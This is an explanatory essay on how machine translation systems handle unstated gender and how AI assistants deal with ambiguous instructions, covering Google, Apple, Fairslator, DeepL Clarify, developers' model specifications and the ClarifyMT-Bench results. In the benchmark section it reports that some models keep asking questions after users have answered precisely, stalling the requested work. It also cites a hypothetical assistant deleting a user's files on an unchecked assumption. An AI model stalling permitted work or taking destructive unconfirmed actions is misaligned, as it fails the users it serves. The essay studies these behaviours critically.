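Google Translate still shows paired translations for single words in several languages, and for short phrases and sentences in fewer, according to Google's undated help page. The two versions appear in alphabetical order by label, which puts "feminine" first in English. In some cases the user gets one translation and a message that gender-specific translations are "limited", so the user at least knows that another version may exist.

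Coverage has gaps even in supported languages. Finnish-to-English translation has had the feature since 2020, but Savoldi and colleagues still got translations with a single gender for the Finnish sentences they tried in 2025.

A newer feature deals with tone and idiom. In *Get more context and understand translations more deeply with new AI-powered updates*, Sheets (2026) announced that the Translate app would offer alternative wordings with tips on when to use each one. Users can tap "understand" for an explanation or "ask" to describe their own situation. The feature launched in the United States and India in February 2026. It could help someone choose between a formal and an informal phrase, but users have to seek this help themselves, so it does less for people who don't know there is anything to ask.

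### One translation with switches

Two versions are enough for "I am a doctor" but not for "The secretary was angry with the boss." Either person could be a man or a woman, so the sentence has four versions in Spanish. Google's and Microsoft's methods would offer two at most, one where both are men and one where both are women. A sentence with *n* people of unknown gender has up to 2ⁿ versions, so one with four people could have 16.

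Garg, Gheini and colleagues (2024), in *Generating Gender Alternatives in Machine Translation*, avoid the long list by producing one translation with switchable phrases:

(El secretario / La secretaria) estaba (enojado / enojada) con (el jefe / la jefa).

Each phrase is linked to the English word that controls it. "El secretario" and "enojado" ("angry") both link to "secretary", so they change together, while "el jefe" changes with "boss". The links prevent a user from producing ungrammatical sentences such as "El secretario estaba enojada", and they let the user make one choice per person instead of comparing four sentences.

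Ordinary training text doesn't contain such phrases, so the researchers built a series of programs to add them. One program marks each person in the English as masculine, feminine or ambiguous. If anyone is ambiguous, another program rewrites the existing translation twice, once with all the ambiguous people as men and once with them all as women. It uses Saunders and Byrne's lattice rescoring method, which allows only gender to change. Words that are the same in both versions stay as they are, and words that differ become a switchable phrase. The last program links each phrase to a person.

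A translation model then trains on the result and learns to write the phrases and links itself. For the links, the researchers trained one of its attention heads to focus on the right English word:

total loss = translation loss − (λ ÷ k) Σ log Pᵢ.

Here *k* is the number of switchable phrases, Pᵢ is the weight the head gives to the correct person when the model writes phrase *i*, and λ sets how much the links matter. After training, the model produces everything in a single pass, without a separate detector or rewriter.

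The test combined sentences that mention one to three people of unknown gender with MT-GenEval sentences that state the gender. In the table, *precision* is the share that needed alternatives among the sentences that got them, and *recall* is the share that got alternatives among the sentences that needed them. The last column gives the difference in BLEU between masculine and feminine versions, first for an ordinary model and then for the new one.

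| English into | Precision | Recall | Phrases linked to the right person | Gender gap in BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 94% | 92% | 93% | 10.4 → 1.0 |
| Portuguese | 92% | 94% | 94% | 12.5 → 1.1 |
| Italian | 94% | 89% | 95% | 11.6 → 3.2 |
| German | 87% | 88% | 94% | 8.6 → 0.8 |
| French | 87% | 87% | 93% | 8.1 → 0.8 |
| Russian | 81% | 77% | 91% | 5.3 → 1.5 |

General translation quality stayed the same in German and Spanish and fell by 0.3 to 0.7 BLEU points in the other languages.

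The links are less reliable than they look, because a sentence often has several. If each link is right 92.5% of the time and errors are independent, all three links in a Spanish sentence with three phrases are right only about 79% of the time. Of the phrases the model wrote, 62% in Spanish and only 38% in Russian appeared in the human translation, though many of the mismatches are probably harmless differences in wording. When the researchers' programs added switches to an existing human translation, the figures were 88% for Spanish and 87% for Russian.

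Apple, where most of the researchers worked, uses the method in its Translate app. According to Apple's *Improving How Machine Translations Handle Grammatical Gender Ambiguity*, the feature arrived with iOS 17 and covers translation from English into Spanish, French and Portuguese. It offers only masculine and feminine forms, but Garg and colleagues suggest their method could also produce neutral ones with suitable training data.

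A user could also ask a chatbot for every version. *Gender Bias in Machine Translation and The Era of Large Language Models* (2024) reports that an early ChatGPT got 16 of 50 sentences entirely right when told to give all possible gender alternatives in Italian. It left out valid alternatives for half of the sentences, and every missing one contained a feminine form. It also gave alternatives that the English ruled out, translating "mother" as "padre" ("father") and "fratello" ("brother"). Because the test used an early version, it is weak evidence about current models.

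### Asking in the user's own language

Showing alternatives helps only users who can choose between them. Fairslator's *Google Translate versus gender bias* points out that "feminine" and "masculine" are technical terms that don't indicate who is meant. If someone enters "How do you like your new doctor?" and gets a translation labelled "feminine", the label could refer to the doctor, the listener or the speaker, and a user who can't read the translation can't tell which.

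Měchura designed Fairslator to avoid this. The user first gets a translation from an ordinary system such as Google Translate or DeepL. Fairslator compares it with the English and looks for places where the translator chose one of several possible readings. It then asks about the person in everyday words taken from the English sentence, such as "Who is the doctor? A man or a woman?", and changes the grammar of the translation to match the answer. For example, "Das ist mein neuer Arzt" ("This is my new doctor") would become "Das ist meine neue Ärztin" if the user answered that the doctor is a woman.

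In *When the machine asks the human*, Měchura told Hesse that he wanted the questions to make sense to people who have never heard that other languages have male and female words. The tool also asks about formality and number, and it can produce German forms with a gender star. It started in 2022 by translating English into German and Czech, and added Irish and French later that year.

Měchura's Fairslator uses hand-written rules, whereas Google's rewriter learned from data. He reports that Google showed alternatives mainly for simple sentences, while Fairslator also handled a longer one about a nurse who keeps treating a patient when the doctor has stopped. This is based on his own trials, and he acknowledges that he hasn't properly compared the two systems. Hand-written rules take work for every new language and can miss constructions their author didn't foresee.

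### DeepL's Clarify

In March 2025, DeepL, a major commercial translator, introduced Clarify, a feature that asks users questions. It asks about things such as gender, words with several meanings, names, numbers, idioms, abbreviations and specialised terms, according to The Star's *DeepL announces interactive translation feature to 'clarify' context*. It can also ask about ambiguous dates, such as 03/04/2025, an example from DeepL's launch announcement.

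In DeepL's *How we made Clarify*, three of the system's developers describe how they trained models to recognise when to ask a question. Language experts collected examples of useful questions, many about gender and others about formality or word meaning, and the developers used such examples for training. In tests, early versions asked some unnecessary questions and missed others that were needed.

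For long texts, the developers concluded that users didn't want to see all the questions at once after everything had been translated, although that would have been easiest to build. They group related questions so that a user doesn't have to state a lawyer's gender every time the lawyer appears. Grouping can go wrong if the text mentions two lawyers, which may be why one developer calls the number of questions a balancing act. The developers also cut the time needed to produce questions from 20 seconds in the first prototypes to about two in the released version.

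At launch, Clarify worked between English and German for paying subscribers, according to heise online's *DeepL*. DeepL planned to add more languages, but its undated product page, *Clarify*, still mentions only those two. Most of the public information about Clarify comes from DeepL, whose accounts omit how often it asks an unnecessary question or misses an ambiguity.

The missed ambiguities matter more than they would in a system that never asks. One of the developers says he can be confident that no ambiguities remain because he sees the questions Clarify has asked. A user who has answered three questions may reasonably assume the same, and so be less likely to doubt a default that Clarify used for a fourth choice it didn't detect.

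DeepL says the business platform it launched in spring 2026 has quality checks that flag missing context or possible ambiguity for a company's language experts. An expert can understand a technical warning that would confuse an ordinary user, but may not know what the writer meant.

### Do people want to answer?

An older product gives some reason to doubt that users want to resolve ambiguities themselves. Logovista, a rule-based English-to-Japanese translator sold for about two decades from 1992, let users mark the structure of a sentence or choose among Japanese wordings. Its developers put considerable effort into these tools. Wright (2026) recalls in *The Logovista English–Japanese Machine Translation System* that the tools worked but hardly anyone used them. Users overwhelmingly preferred automatic translation, even when the result was imperfect.

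Wright, who wrote the core of the system, reports this from memory without usage figures. Logovista's users also had a harder task than Fairslator's. Marking which words in a sentence belong together requires some knowledge of grammar, and choosing a Japanese wording requires some Japanese, while almost anyone can answer "A man or a woman?" The experience shows that a working tool can fail because it requires too much of its users, but it doesn't show that people refuse all questions.

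### A rule for when to ask

Decision theory offers a simple rule. Let *q* be the chance that the system's best guess is wrong, *L* the cost of a wrong guess and *c* the cost of a question. The system should ask when

q × L > c.

This is a special case of the *value of information*. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies the concept to language models that act on a user's behalf. The value of a question is the system's expected result after hearing the answer, averaged over the possible answers, minus its expected result if it acts now. If the system guesses, its expected loss is q × L. If the user always knows the answer, asking reduces that loss to zero, so the question is worth q × L.

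The same reasoning can compare asking a question with showing two translations. The numbers in the table are invented. In this example, a question takes the user 5 seconds and reading two labelled translations takes 2. Users don't know the target language, so half of those who need the less likely version fail to choose it. Each cell gives the expected loss in seconds.

| Invented case | Silent default | Two translations | Question |
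|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertain: 30% chance of error, which costs 60 seconds | 18 | 11 | 5 |
| Nearly certain: 1% chance of error, which costs 60 seconds | 0.6 | 2.3 | 5 |
| Nearly certain but serious: 1% chance of error, which costs 1,200 seconds | 12 | 8 | 5 |

The system should ask about gender when it is uncertain, as in "I am a doctor", for example, but not when it is nearly certain, as in "My doctor is on maternity leave." The same small doubt would justify a question in a text such as a job reference, where a mistake matters more. A user who reads the target language would always pick the right version, so showing two translations would take only 2 seconds and be the best option for both "I am a doctor" and the job reference.

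Developers could estimate how serious an error is from measurements such as the extra correction time that Savoldi and colleagues recorded. The chance of error is harder to estimate. The obvious source is the translation model's own probabilities, but these are least reliable where the model's default is strongest. A system like OPUS-MT, which translated the mechanic of unstated gender as a man every time, would calculate almost no chance of error and never ask. Developers can avoid this problem by separately checking whether the source states the gender, as Google, Microsoft, and Garg and colleagues do.

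Dong and colleagues ran into a related difficulty. They had GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash estimate the probabilities, generate possible answers and apply the rule to guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight choices and online shopping, but not to translation. The rule matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. But when each question carried a very large penalty, Gemini still asked too many in the guessing games and scored −0.96, while a system that never asked would have scored 0. Gemini had evidently overestimated how much the answers would help.

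### What the rule leaves out

The rule treats every question as equally burdensome and considers each one separately. But a tenth question is probably more annoying than the first, and one answer about a lawyer may settle how to translate twenty words. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) adds that several tasks may need the same person's attention. If the agent searches for the missing fact on one task, that person is free to help with another. For a translator, this means reading the rest of the document before asking about the doctor, because a later "she" may make the question unnecessary.

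Whether to ask also depends on why the system is uncertain. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* cites research that separates uncertainty about what the user wants from uncertainty in the model's predictions. If the text contains "she" but the model can't work out whom it refers to, asking makes the user resolve a reference that the model should have resolved from the text.

Users may not have an answer to a system's question, or may not want to give one. Dong and colleagues warn that questions can draw out sensitive information, and they recommend always letting users decline. Someone's gender can be sensitive, and "A man or a woman?" has no correct answer for a non-binary person unless the tool offers a third option.

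The most serious omission is the effect of errors on people who never see the question. If a patient translates a message about a doctor into German and the gender is wrong, the patient loses little, but the doctor may mind a good deal. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the chance of error is 30%, and that an error is as bad as losing 10 seconds for the patient and 50 seconds for the doctor. The patient's expected loss is 3 seconds, less than the 5 seconds a question takes, so a system that considers only the patient will guess. It should ask, because the expected loss for the two people together is 18 seconds. A company that tunes its product to its users' satisfaction will tend to count only the users' losses.

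Even a rule that counts the time everyone loses can be unfair. If 95% of mechanics are men and an error wastes 60 seconds in total, guessing the masculine form wastes an average of 3 seconds, so the system never asks if asking takes longer than that. This saves time on average, but every error misgenders a woman. A developer who finds this unacceptable has to limit the error rate for each group, or show both forms even where that takes more time on average than guessing.

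## What does translation teach about instructions that leave things open?

People who use general AI assistants also leave things out. Someone who types "Help me write a report" hasn't said what it is about, how long it should be or who will read it. The assistant can guess, offer several versions or ask, much as a translator can with "I am a doctor". Developers publish rules for such cases, and researchers have started to test what models do.

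### What developers' rules say

The Model Spec is OpenAI's public description of how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, which introduced the latest version on October 29, 2026, explains that models need to understand people's intentions to use good judgment where their instructions don't cover a situation. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), a new subsection sets out how earlier conversations, memories and other context should inform a model's idea of what someone wants.

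In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) compared the new Spec with an older version. By his account, a model should cover all the likely readings of an ambiguous question if it can, which resembles showing two translations. It should ask for clarification as needed, or offer a safer alternative. The Spec also warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so give little help with hard cases.

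In an earlier version of the Spec, OpenAI (2025) explains why the document has defaults. A request for code doesn't indicate whether the user wants a detailed explanation or just code that runs. A model could work this out from general principles each time, but its behaviour would be harder to predict. Context alone can override the weakest defaults, called guidelines, so a request to talk like a realistic pirate lifts the guideline against swearing. Overriding other defaults requires an explicit instruction.

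The same version gives the example of a user who says "clean up my desktop" and loses every file on it. It tells models to consider which actions depend on assumptions about the user's goals, and to ask when appropriate. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by Mowshowitz, lists a guideline from the February 2025 version called "State assumptions, and ask clarifying questions when appropriate". A stated assumption takes the user a few seconds to read and lets them see which default the model chose.

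Anthropic relies more on the model's judgment. In *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026), it generally prefers good values and judgment to strict rules, though it accepts that judgment is less predictable and harder to evaluate. It favours clear rules where errors are severe, where a model's judgment may not be reliable enough, or where people could exploit the lack of a firm commitment. By that reasoning, a model can judge how long a report should be, but it may need a rule about deleting files.

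An assistant can use context instead of asking a question, but the user may not notice that it guessed. According to Mowshowitz, models following the Spec should use what they remember about a user silently or naturally where possible. If a woman asks for "I am a doctor" in German, an assistant that remembers her gender can write "Ärztin" without asking. But if she is translating for a male colleague, the word is wrong, and nothing shows her that the assistant made a choice.

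These documents describe what developers want models to do, which may differ from what the models actually do. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) notes that OpenAI writes that its deployed models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".

### Do models ask when they should?

Luo, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested ten language models on 6,120 simulated conversations in *ClarifyMT-Bench*, where "MT" stands for "multi-turn", not machine translation. They began with 1,020 ambiguous requests, 85 for each of 12 kinds of ambiguity. In "Please tell me about the seal", for example, "seal" has several meanings, while "Recommend a good movie" leaves open what counts as good. Language models wrote many of the requests, and two people removed the faulty ones.

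The model had to choose between asking a question and answering. A simulated user then replied precisely, vaguely, off the subject, with a contradiction, with a factual error, or by refusing to explain, and the model had to choose again. Luo and colleagues counted an answer as right after a precise reply or a refusal, and another question as right after the other four. The table shows how often some of the models made the right choice, with two invented systems for comparison. The average covers all six kinds of reply.

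| System | First request (should ask) | Vague reply (should ask again) | Precise reply (should answer) | Refusal (should answer) | Average after a reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 78% | 82% | 69% | 41% | 72% |
| o3 | 72% | 73% | 56% | 57% | 64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 89% | 96% | 49% | 15% | 72% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75% | 95% | 37% | 36% | 75% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 83% | 85% | 70% | 39% | 77% |
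| Qwen 2.5 7B | 87% | 37% | 97% | 73% | 58% |
| Always asks (invented) | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 67% |
| Always answers (invented) | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% | 33% |

Luo and colleagues conclude that models tend to answer too early, which is true of the first request, where GPT-4.1 answered 22% of the time without asking. After a reply, however, six of the ten models erred more often by asking another question than by answering too early. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked again after 63% of the precise replies, and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so after 85% of the refusals. The other four, including o3 and the small Qwen model, still erred mostly by answering too early.

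They also report that accuracy falls sharply as a conversation continues, but this may come from how they scored it. GPT-4.1's accuracy drops from 78% on the first turn to 57% on the second. Yet its average accuracy after a reply was 72%, and 78% of 72% is about 56%. The same multiplication gives the second-turn figure to within one point for all ten models. They therefore seem to have counted a conversation as correct on the second turn only if the model was right both times. Scored this way, accuracy would fall even if the model were equally good at each decision.

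Some of the repeated questions may also have been reasonable. The researchers based the right action on the type of reply and didn't list which details each request needed. Someone who answers "a report on last month's sales" has given a precise answer but hasn't mentioned the length. The tested models date from 2024 and 2025, so the percentages are a poor guide to current models.

### When people would rather not answer questions

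People often leave details out because they don't care about them or because they trust the helper to choose. If the helper asks about each detail, it gives them back the work they wanted to hand over. Users of the Logovista translator seem to have felt this way, since they ignored its tools for resolving ambiguity.

Conversations between people offer some support. Madge, Purver and Poesio (2025), in *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests*, studied 100 dialogues from a building task in the video game Minecraft. One person could see the target structure and gave instructions to another, who placed coloured blocks. The researchers looked at 40 phrases that could refer to more than one thing, such as "the red end", and found a related question near only one of them.

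Builders usually acted on their best guess and then checked with a question such as "like this?". Much of the vagueness did no harm, as when an architect said "that's perfect" and nobody needed to know exactly what "that" meant. When an instruction left out something they needed, builders asked questions such as "what color blocks?", and 77% of the dialogues contained at least one such question.

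Madge and colleagues then gave language models the builder's role. On 16 ambiguous references to objects, Llama 3.3 70B asked a relevant question 5 times and a small version of DeepSeek-R1 asked 3 times, while the human builders never did. But the prompt told the models they must ask a question whenever an instruction might be unclear, so the experiment doesn't show how often they would ask on their own.

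Builders sometimes lost time by guessing. One architect asked for "the same thing on the other side", and the builder guessed wrong and had to redo a lot of work. A model given the same instruction responded with a question about whether to mirror the blocks. The study didn't measure whether such questions would have saved time overall.

The builders' habit works because the architect sees each block appear and the builder can remove it in seconds. The builders also flagged their default by asking "like this?", which invited the architect to correct it. Similarly, when an assistant drafts an English email for an English speaker, the user can read the draft and change it. In these cases a default is often what the user wants. The case for a default is much weaker when the user can't read the German translation, or when the assistant sends the email itself.

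### Separate the requests that have a right answer

Translation research offers four lessons for testing and instructing general assistants. One is to score ambiguous and clear cases separately. Retraining can make a system better at using "she" when the text calls for it, but leave it favoring one gender just as strongly when the text gives no cue. A single accuracy figure doesn't show this difference.

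ClarifyMT-Bench, a test of assistants, has the same problem. Every first request is ambiguous, so a system that always asks gets a perfect score on the first turn and would average 67% after a reply, more than o3. A better test would pair each request with a copy that supplies the missing detail, such as "Write a report" and "Write a two-page report on last month's sales for my manager". A model would get credit only if it treated the two differently, as in the minimal pairs that test whether a translator uses "he" and "she".

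Sorting the requests is harder than in translation, though. Naik, Srinivasan and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of the Role of Incompleteness and Ambiguity*, define a question as incomplete if even an all-knowing expert couldn't answer it, and as ambiguous if the expert would give more than one answer. With no such expert available, they inferred the category from the conversation. They called a question possibly incomplete if the model replied with a question and the person answered it, and possibly ambiguous if the model answered and the person then had to add something.

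They applied this to GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old model, on six collections of questions. In the collections that needed longer conversations, the two categories together accounted for the questions the model did not answer correctly the first time. But this is nearly circular, because the categories depend on what the model did. For example, a plain mistake counts as ambiguity if the user corrects it.

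In an example from Naik, Srinivasan and colleagues, a child's height in feet is the square root of 4. The model answers "+2 or −2", and the person replies that heights are positive. The practical test counts this question as ambiguous, although the word "height" already ruled out a negative answer. They could have avoided this by labelling the questions before any model saw them, as researchers do with gender cues.

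Even labels made in advance can be doubtful. ClarifyMT-Bench labels "I need the weather forecast for New York" ambiguous because it doesn't mention a time. Most people would expect the forecast for today or the next few days, and a clarifying question would annoy them. A test therefore also needs requests with several possible readings but one obvious intention, like "My doctor is on maternity leave" in translation.

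### Measure the default before writing a rule

To tell what an instruction does, a developer has to know what the model does without it. For example, when Merx and colleagues described a public forum to Gemma, most of its Hindi translations were formal, but most were also formal without the description.

The same method would work for OpenAI's example of a request for code. A developer could send many such requests, count how many answers include a long explanation, and decide whether a rule is necessary. An unnecessary rule can do damage, as when an explanation of inclusive French led models to make every sentence neutral.

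This matters even more when a developer relies on judgment, because there is no written rule to predict the default from. The default also needs to be measured again for each new model.

However, researchers can count only the readings that somebody has thought of. They would recognize the 128 masculine translations of "mechanic" as a default only if they knew that a feminine form exists. Counting also tends to miss rare disasters. If an assistant deletes the wrong files once in a thousand attempts, a test of 100 attempts has about a 90% chance of finding no such error (0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90). A rule against deleting files without permission should therefore not depend on the results of such a test.

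### Noticing a gap and acting on it

Language models often labelled an English sentence as needing neutral wording and then translated it with gendered words. Similarly, an assistant that doesn't ask for clarification may have missed that the instruction left something open, or may have detected this and answered anyway. An assistant that missed it needs help finding what is missing, while one that detected it needs a different instruction or different training. Luo and colleagues suspect that developers train models mainly to be helpful and fluent, which encourages confident answers.

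ClarifyAgent, the proposed remedy, divides the decision into steps. The model first marks each detail as present, missing or contradictory. It then guesses what kind of user it has, updates its record of the details, and only then decides whether to ask. With the small model Llama 3.1 8B, this raised average accuracy from 71% to 88% after a reply and from 44% to 82% after a refusal.

More reasoning alone didn't have this effect. When the researchers just told the Llama model to think step by step, its average fell to 65%, and it asked another question after 87% of the precise replies. Without the guess about the user, another small model, Qwen 2.5 7B, scored 82% instead of 88%.

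Real users would probably benefit less, because ClarifyAgent chooses among the same six user types that the researchers used to generate the conversations, and real people don't fit those types as neatly.

The improvement also doesn't prove that the original models had noticed what the requests left out, because Luo and colleagues scored only the choice between asking and answering. A researcher could test noticing and asking separately by having a model list what a request leaves out, then giving it the same request in a new conversation to see whether it asks. The difference between the two abilities may be smaller than in neutral translation. Asking "Which kind of seal do you mean?" takes little skill once a model has noticed the ambiguity, whereas a neutral Italian sentence may need a new structure. In ClarifyMT-Bench, the models that were better at choosing between asking and answering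 also tended to write better questions.

### Describe the situation where norms vary

A rule such as "be formal with strangers" can suit a Hindi forum but sound stiff in a German one. A description of the forum lets a model apply each language's customs, if it knows them. OpenAI has moved in this direction. According to KIberblick, its new Spec tells models to follow relevant social norms by default and drops most of the detailed style rules so that users' preferences count for more.

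The advice to describe the situation also applies within one language. An assistant asked to "tell my colleague the draft isn't good enough" could write a blunt message or a gentle one. If the user adds that the colleague started last week, the assistant has a reason to be gentle. That detail is also relevant to choices the user didn't think about, such as whether to offer help.

Gemma's Javanese translations suggest that a description is less reliable than a direct instruction when the model doesn't know the custom well. A direct instruction is also better when the user knows exactly what they want.

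Following a custom can also be wrong in itself. For example, a model that copies Hindi Wikipedia's use of honorifics will refer to women less respectfully than to men. A developer who objects has to write a rule to override the custom, so descriptions work best where variation between settings is acceptable.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Měchura could list all twelve readings of "I would like to ask whether this is your new doctor" because his scheme covers only gender, number and formality. Nobody could write such a list for "Help me write a report". The request obviously leaves the subject and length open, but the report could also vary in its argument, its sources, what it omits and how critical it is of the reader's own department.

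Grammar also makes a translator's choices easy to find. "Ärztin" is feminine, so a program can compare it with the English and detect that the translator added a gender. A report has no such marker. If it omits the cost of a project, the text doesn't show whether the author decided that cost was irrelevant or never considered it. Methods that detect an added gender and offer the alternative therefore have no direct equivalent for most open-ended work. Similar methods may still suit requests with a limited number of settings, such as booking a flight.

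The information missing from an instruction may not exist yet. A doctor has a gender whether or not the translator knows it, but someone who wants an assistant to rank essays by "originality" may not have decided whether that means new ideas, an unusual style or an unusual structure. Holter, Sevastjanova and colleagues (2026), in *Let Me Clarify*, call such descriptions *soft*, meaning that they allow many valid interpretations. They point out that people may discover what they mean only after seeing the results, and may change their minds as they go.

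A question can therefore influence what the user wants. Asking "Is the doctor a man or a woman?" has no effect on the doctor, but asking "Do you mean new ideas or an unusual style?" may lead the user to forget about structure. Holter and colleagues warn that too much guidance can steer people towards particular interpretations. They also note that a description can be ambiguous to one user and clear to another, so no fixed list of ambiguous requests would suit everyone. For a soft request, a rough attempt that the user can correct may work better than a question. The Minecraft builders did something similar when they placed a few blocks and asked "like this?".
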